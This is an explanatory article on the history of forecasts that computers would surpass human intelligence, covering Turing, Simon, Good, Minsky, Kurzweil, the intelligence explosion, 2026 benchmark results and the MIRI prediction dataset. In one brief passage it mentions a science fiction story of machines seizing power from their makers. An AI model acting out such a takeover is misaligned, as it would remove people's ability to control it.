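# Predictions that computers will exceed human intelligence within twenty years, and the science fiction attached to them

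## What "exceeding human intelligence" means

Since 1950, researchers and futurists have repeatedly predicted that computers would be smarter than people within twenty years. These forecasts are part of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a project. Whether such a machine is really thinking is a separate question, which the forecasts mostly don't address.

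The prediction that computers will exceed human intelligence is too vague for anyone to say on which day it came true. It needs to specify which tasks count. Pocket calculators have been better than people at long division since the 1970s, but few people took that as a defeat for the human mind. It also needs to specify which people the computer must beat, since the average adult, a trained professional and the best living specialist set very different standards. Cost matters too. A machine that needs $10,000 to answer a question that a person would answer for $10 has matched the person in one sense, but not in a way that matters to employers. Finally, the prediction needs to specify whether the program must work alone or may rely on help, such as software that engineers wrote to keep its notes or a person who steps in when it gets stuck. Changing any of these conditions changes the date,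 sometimes by decades.

### Five thresholds

Forecasters have used at least five different marks, which come here in rough order of difficulty.

The oldest test is a conversation game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then has to say which is which. The machine does well if interrogators cannot reliably tell. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the game in 2025 with five-minute conversations. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, a model from the American company OpenAI, for the human 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a persona, and 36% when they did not. So machines can pass with the right instructions, but seeming human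 for five minutes is a narrow skill, and hardly anyone concluded that machines now outthought people.

Beating experts at one task is a harder standard to meet in most fields, but it is easy to identify when a computer has met it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, though it could do nothing except play chess.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military automation that almost nobody read, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). A few years later, a group of researchers came up with the phrase independently while planning a book about machines with general abilities. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to include even chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later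 co-founded DeepMind, suggested the new name.

The trouble is that "roughly the full range" leaves a lot of room, and people have filled it differently:

- GovAI's *New Survey*, from a British research centre on AI policy, has AGI as systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 sets the bar at highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work.
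- ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from a foundation that builds tests for AI, makes it a matter of learning: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

These definitions describe three different machines. A machine that had memorised most office work might satisfy OpenAI's charter but fall short of ARC Prize's definition because it learned a new board game more slowly than a child. As Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term started in technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. Every forecast of AGI therefore needs to include a definition.

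High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is an attempt at a stricter definition. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses it for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This settles the four open questions of which tasks count, whom machines are compared with, whether cost matters and whether they may have help. The group also asks about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both concern what is feasible, so a country could reach them and still choose to keep its human judges. Although the two sound similar, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers who answered in late 2024 put them 56 years apart, which suggests how much the wording of a question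 can affect the answers.

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best human specialists in practically every intellectual field, not just in a narrow area. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

The order is only rough, because HLMI covers physical work and superintelligence does not. A machine that outdid every physicist and lawyer would count as a superintelligence, but it would fall short of HLMI if no robot could yet repair a boiler as cheaply as a plumber.

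### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Many forecasters expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, and the reason goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good, who also put dates on the event, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (This is superintelligence under an older name.) His argument then runs as follows:

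1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than any person can.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, since people, who are worse designers, managed to build it.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.

Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which machines design better machines, so capability rises very fast. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

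The argument for an intelligence explosion is weakest in its claim that progress would be fast. Suppose a machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. If the design job stays equally hard, the generations take twelve months, then six, then three, and any number of them fit inside two years. If each round of improvements is instead three times as hard to find as the last, the generations take twelve months, then eighteen, then twenty-seven, and progress slows down even though machines do all the work. Whether there is an explosion depends on whether the designers' skill grows faster than the difficulty of what is left to discover. That is an empirical question, which no definition settles, including Good's. Research also has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

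Present-day versions of the argument require only a machine that can do the work of AI researchers. Such a machine could come well before one that surpasses everybody at everything, which was Good's starting point. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) describes it as AI that sets its own goals and optimises itself, whereas earlier models improved only through outside input such as training data. It quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that such systems did not yet exist but might arrive before most institutions were ready.

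In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published estimates of how much AI could speed up its own development. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) summarises their paper as saying that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, one company's present computing capacity would equal the labour of at least several million excellent researchers. In some models, progress then becomes ten times faster within a year and a half of full automation, so a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks. Models of this kind have to assume how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which nobody has measured for a fully automated laboratory because none exists.

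"Singularity" is often used as a synonym for all this, but its meaning is slightly different. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word in a 1993 essay, borrowing it from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual equations stop giving usable answers. In popular use, it means the period after machines surpass humans, when change is said to become too fast to foresee. Unlike an intelligence explosion, which is a mechanism, a singularity is a claim about what people could predict afterwards, and either could occur without the other. Vinge allowed that enhancing human brains could lead to a singularity without any self-improving machine, and an explosion that levelled off early might leave the future about as foreseeable as before. A singularity is also harder to date than an intelligence explosion, since an observer would have to decide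 when prediction had failed.

### GPT-6 Astra: which thresholds has it met?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a good test of this vocabulary because its results support different conclusions. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-grade mathematics problems. On the same day, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

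ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and people can solve all of the games. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long histories for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The headline is somewhat overstated, since a harness only stores and returns what the model has worked out. But TNW is right that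 the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, was unequal, because Sol had only the Standard harness. In that harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The help a model gets changes its score by 37 percentage points, and it seems defensible to call either score the fair one. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model in the Standard harness loses much of that memory.

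Astra clearly meets the threshold of beating experts at one task. Probably no single mathematician could score 98% across all the fields in FrontierMath. But its problems have definite answers, and a good part of a mathematician's job is choosing which problems are worth solving. Passing a conversation test is an easier threshold, and an older model had already met it.

For AGI, the verdict depends on the definition. ARC Prize's standard is learning as efficiently as a human, and within its games the evidence that Astra meets it is strong. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The players were about 500 members of the general public who were not selected for skill at puzzles, so the comparison is with a different group of people than in mathematics. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call the model AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect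 score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. Near-perfect scores are also no longer rare, as models from Google and Anthropic were above 97% too on ARC Prize's leaderboard in November 2026.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about how historians will see the moment, not as an official declaration. When a reporter asked whether this was the formal announcement, Brockman's answer was of little use to forecasters. According to Huxiu, he said AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

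Later models have not settled the question. The management scholar Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which excludes physical work and most of what people do in their jobs. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with gaps in unexpected places. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed only that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains", while users complained that it misread what they wanted.

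Whether computers have reached HLMI or superintelligence remains an open question, and two tests on a computer could hardly settle it. Astra's cost is even evidence that they haven't. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand human attempts.

Researchers' views on AGI vary as much as its definitions. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Another 24.3% expected AGI within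 two years, and 5.9% said superintelligence already exists. But 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought the same of superintelligence.

The 22.3% figure represents 23 people. Even if a sample of this size were random, the true share could easily be between 14% and 30%. An online poll may also attract people with strong views, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. Playtech cautions that the result is not a consensus of the field. The respondents don't seem to have all ranked the thresholds in the same order, since 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement already exists, slightly more than said so of AGI. The safest reading is that a noticeable minority of published researchers think AGI already exists, and that a larger group thinks the field still lacks a basic idea.

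Two science fiction stories accompany the forecasts. In the uprising story, machines seize power from their makers or destroy them. In the simulation story, a civilisation with enough computing power runs ancestor simulations, which simulate past people in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. In this story, we may already be living in one.

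## Predictions from Turing to Kurzweil

The famous predictions came in two waves, the first by the founders of computing and AI between 1950 and about 1970, and the second by a group of futurists starting in the late 1980s. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early predictions. He concluded that several of the founders were far too optimistic, but that popular retellings exaggerate what some of them had promised.

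### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) predicted that by about 2000 a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly. He thought this would take a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of 1950. He also predicted, less precisely, that by the end of the century word usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

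Many retellings treat Turing's precise prediction as the test itself, so that a machine "passes" once it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that these figures come from the forecast, not the criterion. Turing started from a guessing game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. The forecast is easier to satisfy than a requirement that nobody can tell machine from human, which would reduce interrogators' accuracy to 50%, the rate expected by chance.

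*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the peer-reviewed results of a conversation experiment first reported in 2025, which covered 1,023 games. When GPT-4.5 adopted the persona of an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's limit of 70%. Without that persona, they still stayed under the limit overall, although the undergraduates among them reached 72%. By his own figures, Turing was about 25 years too early. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a game, published by Jannai and colleagues in 2023, in which over 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with one hidden partner. Players recognised the bots only 60% of the time, so Turing's error may be slightly smaller, but they had no human alongside the bot for comparison.

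Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Interrogators identified the human correctly in 77% of its games, and in 73% of those with paid online participants. The second figure is only three points above the 70% maximum in Turing's forecast, so that maximum is not very demanding. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. People in 1966 had no polite chatbots to compare it with, so it might have done better or worse then.

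Five minutes is also short, and later experiments have given people longer. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit and ran the game in Finnish. They expected the model, ChatGPT 5.2, to fail, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but even with a generous margin of error the judges' accuracy is below 70%. Segersven and Henttonen add that other versions of the test have produced different results, and they treat the outcome as depending on the judges as well as the machine.

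Turing would probably have been more surprised by how the models won than by the fact that they won. He imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and sonnets, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games and mostly made small talk. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Turing partly foresaw this when he wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in its sums.

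Turing's estimate of the storage needed was further off than his date. Personal computers had about as much working memory as he allowed, 125 megabytes, around 2000, but nobody knew what program to put in it. Llama-3.1-405B, which also passed with the persona, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed, though a much smaller program might conceivably pass.

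Turing's prediction about language had not come true by 2000 and is still hard to judge, since some people talk casually of models "thinking" and others object. He may have made it partly to bring about the change it described. Jack Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* includes a remark by Turing's friend Robin Gandy that Turing meant the paper as propaganda, to persuade philosophers and scientists to take machine intelligence seriously.

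### A chess champion within ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, which a journal published in early 1958. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected a computer to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

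The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages of the talk, which help explain Simon and Newell's confidence. Computers of the time handled what Simon called well-structured problems, such as scheduling a factory, which a person can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions aren't like that. No formula can supply the wording of a sick-leave policy, for example. Simon and Newell believed they had found a way to tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer.

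Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had some evidence for their predictions. With J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other computers could design small electric motors and play a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois was composing counterpoint. Simon gave the predictions a ten-year deadline, though he warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

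Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which makes the chess prediction 29 years late if the ten years run from publication. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, assessed all four predictions a few months after the match, on a mailing list where people were making new ones. He noted that the match was not for an official world title, though Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player. For the theorem prediction, he proposed the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years until software at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. The solution came 28 years late and fulfilled only half of the prediction, because a human had thought of the problem.

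Sullivan could not think of anything that matched the music prediction. He found the psychology prediction hard to assess, although computer models had certainly become influential. It was wrong as a claim about *most* theories by 1968.

The same talk contains a much larger claim, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". It gives no date, so the claim can't be checked against a deadline.

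### Good's moving date

Before publishing his famous argument for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good estimated when it would happen. In the IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His estimate assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The "explosion" would follow, and people would no longer need to work.

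Good (1962) suggested that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and with a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design its successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. The step from lizard to baby was the weak one, because it assumed that the lizard already had the hard part of intelligence and that the rest was mostly a matter of scale.

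*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In it Good said only that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. His central date in 1962 had been 1978, so the expected wait had grown from sixteen years to twenty-four. None of the dates proved right, but Good deserves credit for giving ranges and for changing his mind in print.

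### "Within twenty years"

Simon wrote in a 1960 essay that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This sentence did the most to make twenty years the period associated with such predictions. He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, so some retellings give the deadline as 1985 instead of 1980. Machines could not do all the work that people could in either year.

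But the sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it. If a machine works ten times as fast as a clerk and twice as fast as a gardener, a firm with only a few machines will put them in the office and hire people for the garden, even though the machines are faster at both jobs. Simon expected people to keep work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

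Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. He is right about the economics, since Simon was not predicting the end of human employment, and nothing in the sentence requires machines to be cheaper than people. The technical claim is harder to excuse, because Simon said machines would be able to do every job, and comparative advantage is compatible with that. His list of jobs people would keep has proved more accurate than his date, because robots still struggle with rough ground and unfamiliar objects.

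### Minsky and *Life* magazine

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016 without seeing it. In 1967 he went further and wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", with few parts of the intellect beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant the 1990s. The claim was hardly true by 1997, though it could be argued that it has come true in the 2020s.

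Minsky probably did not make the most dramatic prediction attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years" and would reach genius level a few months after it began educating itself. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal and decades later still called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

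Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also describes Shakey as ready to explore the moon for months without instructions, although at the time the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Raphael said the team was changing computers and had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, who nevertheless described the robot hurrying between offices.

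Minsky's account of what he did believe in 1970 is also open to some doubt. He later said he had shared the "realism" of his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range dates from 1981, and the range fits badly with Minsky's 1967 prediction of "within a generation". The fair correction is to drop the *Life* quotation and keep the 1967 one.

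### Why the problem looked small

Chess partly explains these early predictions. Many of the first AI researchers thought that brilliant chess drew on the core of human intelligence, so a program that played it brilliantly would have captured principles that applied everywhere else. Many excellent chess players are otherwise unexceptional, which might have been a reason to doubt this. Deep Blue eventually won by searching about 200 million positions a second, an ability that was no help with ordinary conversation.

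To make a machine think like a person, researchers needed to know how people think, and according to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them believed they would find out within a matter of years. Some also thought the hardware was nearly sufficient. A 2015 Samsung smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704, yet in 1961 Minsky said it was still possible that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it.

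Many well-informed people were unconvinced. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple function. That is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's models. At the same discussion, after hearing Minsky's bets about what computers would do, John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, asked whether he would live to see them settled.

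A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of how common the optimism was. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. They said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence:

| Expected arrival | Implied date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| In 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
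| In more than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

Even among specialists, about one in four held the view that the legend attributes to the whole field. In all, 59% expected such machines by 2022, which was still too early. Michie's respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, so firm beliefs and casual guesses count equally.

### What Dreyfus objected

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most substantial critic of the early programme. He wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He observed that researchers in game-playing, translation and problem-solving had all got impressive results on simple cases, announced that the rest would follow, and then slowed down. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon.

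Dreyfus argued that people don't solve problems by the methods programmers were using. A good chess player sees that one part of the board matters and only then starts counting out moves, whereas a program had to search. With about thirty legal moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means about 700 million sequences, and looking ten ahead means almost 600 trillion. Heuristics cut these numbers down, but somebody had to write them, and Dreyfus doubted that explicit rules could capture a person's sense of what is relevant. Similarly, he argued that people use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, usually without noticing the ambiguity, while a rule-based program would need further rules to determine which context was relevant.

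Historians disagree about Dreyfus. Some describe him as badly informed about the field and rightly ignored. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them until he read Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he found largely correct about the AI of its day and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did.

Dreyfus's argument was weaker on chess. A program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and thirty years later Deep Blue beat the best human player through extensive search, without any humanlike sense of the board. But that worked only because chess has fixed rules and a small board. Dreyfus also tended to write "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the 1960s. If we read him as criticising those techniques, today's models are not much of a counterexample, because they learn context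 from vast numbers of examples and not from rules that programmers wrote.

### The silence after 1973

Dated forecasts of human-level machines became scarce after about 1973, following years of growing disappointment. In 1966 an official American report found no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and the government cancelled its funding for the research. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and American military funding fell around then too. Danny Hillis, who became a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, remembered the field as growing explosively when he arrived. He said that a few years later the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations.

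Researchers kept working and turned to expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. Investors got very excited, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was about commercial products rather than machines with general intelligence. Older researchers remembered the 1960s and urged caution. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, they coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow.

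Almost no forecasts are recorded from these years. One collection of published predictions contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between Michie's and one in 2005. For about two decades most AI researchers, having learned from earlier mistakes, did not promise human-level machines, so it is unfair to say that they have done so continuously since the 1950s.

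### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The people who revived the practice of forecasting specific dates mostly reasoned from the growth of computing power rather than from progress in AI programs. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would equal people in about forty years, around 2030.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence. The forecast is flawed because it is hard to refute. A defender could say that Vinge promised only the technological means, and that the chips of 2023 may turn out to have been powerful enough.

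The inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the dates that people now quote most. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date and added 2045 for the singularity, by which he meant a transformation in human capability, with machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Unlike Good, Kurzweil has not moved his dates, and he repeated both in a 2024 book.

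Kurzweil had accepted a harder test of his 2029 prediction than the experiments of 2025 and 2026, so their results do not settle it. In 2002 he bet publicly on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with every candidate. Jones and Bergen's tests lasted at most fifteen minutes and used interrogators with no special training. They acknowledge that a test lasting hours, or one with expert judges, might still distinguish people from machines.

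In the table below, an error of "at least" so many years runs from the last date the forecaster allowed to late 2026.

| Made | Forecaster and claim | Date named | Horizon | Outcome and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | 50 years | True by 2025, about 25 years late |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1968 | 10 years | True in 1997, 29 years late |
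| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1968 | 10 years | Proof only, in 1996, 28 years late |
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: music that critics value; most psychology as programs | 1968 | 10 years | Music hard to score; psychology wrong |
| 1959 | Good: a useful artificial brain, then an explosion | 1972–1989 | About 20 years | No explosion; at least 37 years late |
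| 1960 | Simon: machines can do any work a person can | 1980 | 20 years | Not yet; at least 46 years late |
| 1961 | Minsky: machines may surpass us in our lifetime | He died in 2016 | 55 years | Not in his lifetime |
| 1962 | Good: an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years | Not yet; at least 48 years late |
| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | 35 years | Not yet; at least 26 years late |
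| 1967 | Minsky: AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1992–1997 | 25–30 years | Missed; disputed today |
| 1970 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | About 24 years | Not yet; at least 22 years late |
| 1988 | Moravec: machines equal to people | About 2030 | About 40 years | Open |
| 1993 | Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | 30 years | Apparently missed; his outer limit is 2030 |
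| 1999 | Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | 30 years | Open under the rules of his bet |
| 2005 | Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | 40 years | Open |

Turing's game, the chess match and the theorem proof all came between 25 and 29 years late, but Turing's forecast was proportionally closer than the chess forecast. His prediction took one and a half times as long as he had allowed, while chess took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. The time frames also varied more than the legend suggests. Of these forecasts, only Good's of 1959 and Simon's of 1960 named twenty years.

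## Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

There is an old joke that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. It takes a large collection of dated forecasts to check whether the predicted dates tend to be about twenty years away, and whether this stays true as the years pass.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for a survey of AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for something like a human-level machine. The figures people usually quote about the tendency to predict human-level AI in twenty years come from these 95 predictions.

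### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, first had to make the entries comparable. Some forecasters had given a range and others a single year, and a few were talking about superintelligence or about machines slightly below human level. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, reduced each prediction to one year by these rules:

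- For a range, he took the midpoint.
- For a year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a date that referred only to partial AI or to superintelligence, he used it unchanged, since the collection had about as many of one as of the other.

Converting phrases like "within thirty years" into dates required judgement. The phrase could mean thirty years if read as a deadline, or fifteen if read as a range and represented by its midpoint, which is a large difference when testing a claim about twenty years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, yet Armstrong's rules could put them fifty years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which a forecaster implied that AI was more likely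 than not. In its edited version of the collection, the median date is 2037 by this method and 2030 by Armstrong's.

Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%). They found a similar pattern in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts were no better at these predictions than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

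Even on these figures, "always" is wrong, because about two-thirds of the predictions named some other date. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven were for dates after 2100. At most, predictors favored one ten-year span, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the evidence for that weak.

If the 62 expert predictions were a random sample, the standard error of the 34% would be about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.34 × 0.66 / 62), so the true share could easily be anywhere from 22% to 46%. If forecasters spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, 20% of the dates would fall in any ten-year span. So there probably is a real preference, but it could be slight.

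The sample wasn't random, though, and some entries were not separate predictions. AI Impacts removed repeated statements, predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart, survey results and some entries that were not about general AI. It added a few that the searchers had missed, which left 65. If the 62 "expert" predictions shrank in the same proportion, about 42 would remain, and the plausible range would widen to between 20% and 48%.

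The narrow pool of forecasters is a worse problem, because standard errors don't account for it. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s made 18, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. The futurists discussed the subject on the same mailing lists, so their 18 predictions may represent only a handful of independent opinions. One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, which created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People who searched for predictions through different contacts, for example among machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different dates.

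### The mislabelled column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was the result of a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for how the forecaster had arrived at a date, such as "causal model", "outside view" or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", and 33 were not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

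"Expert authority" apparently meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. An AI researcher who supplied a detailed model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated a researcher's hunch counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey, was among the experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that he was himself among the non-experts, for a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207 that he no longer stood by.

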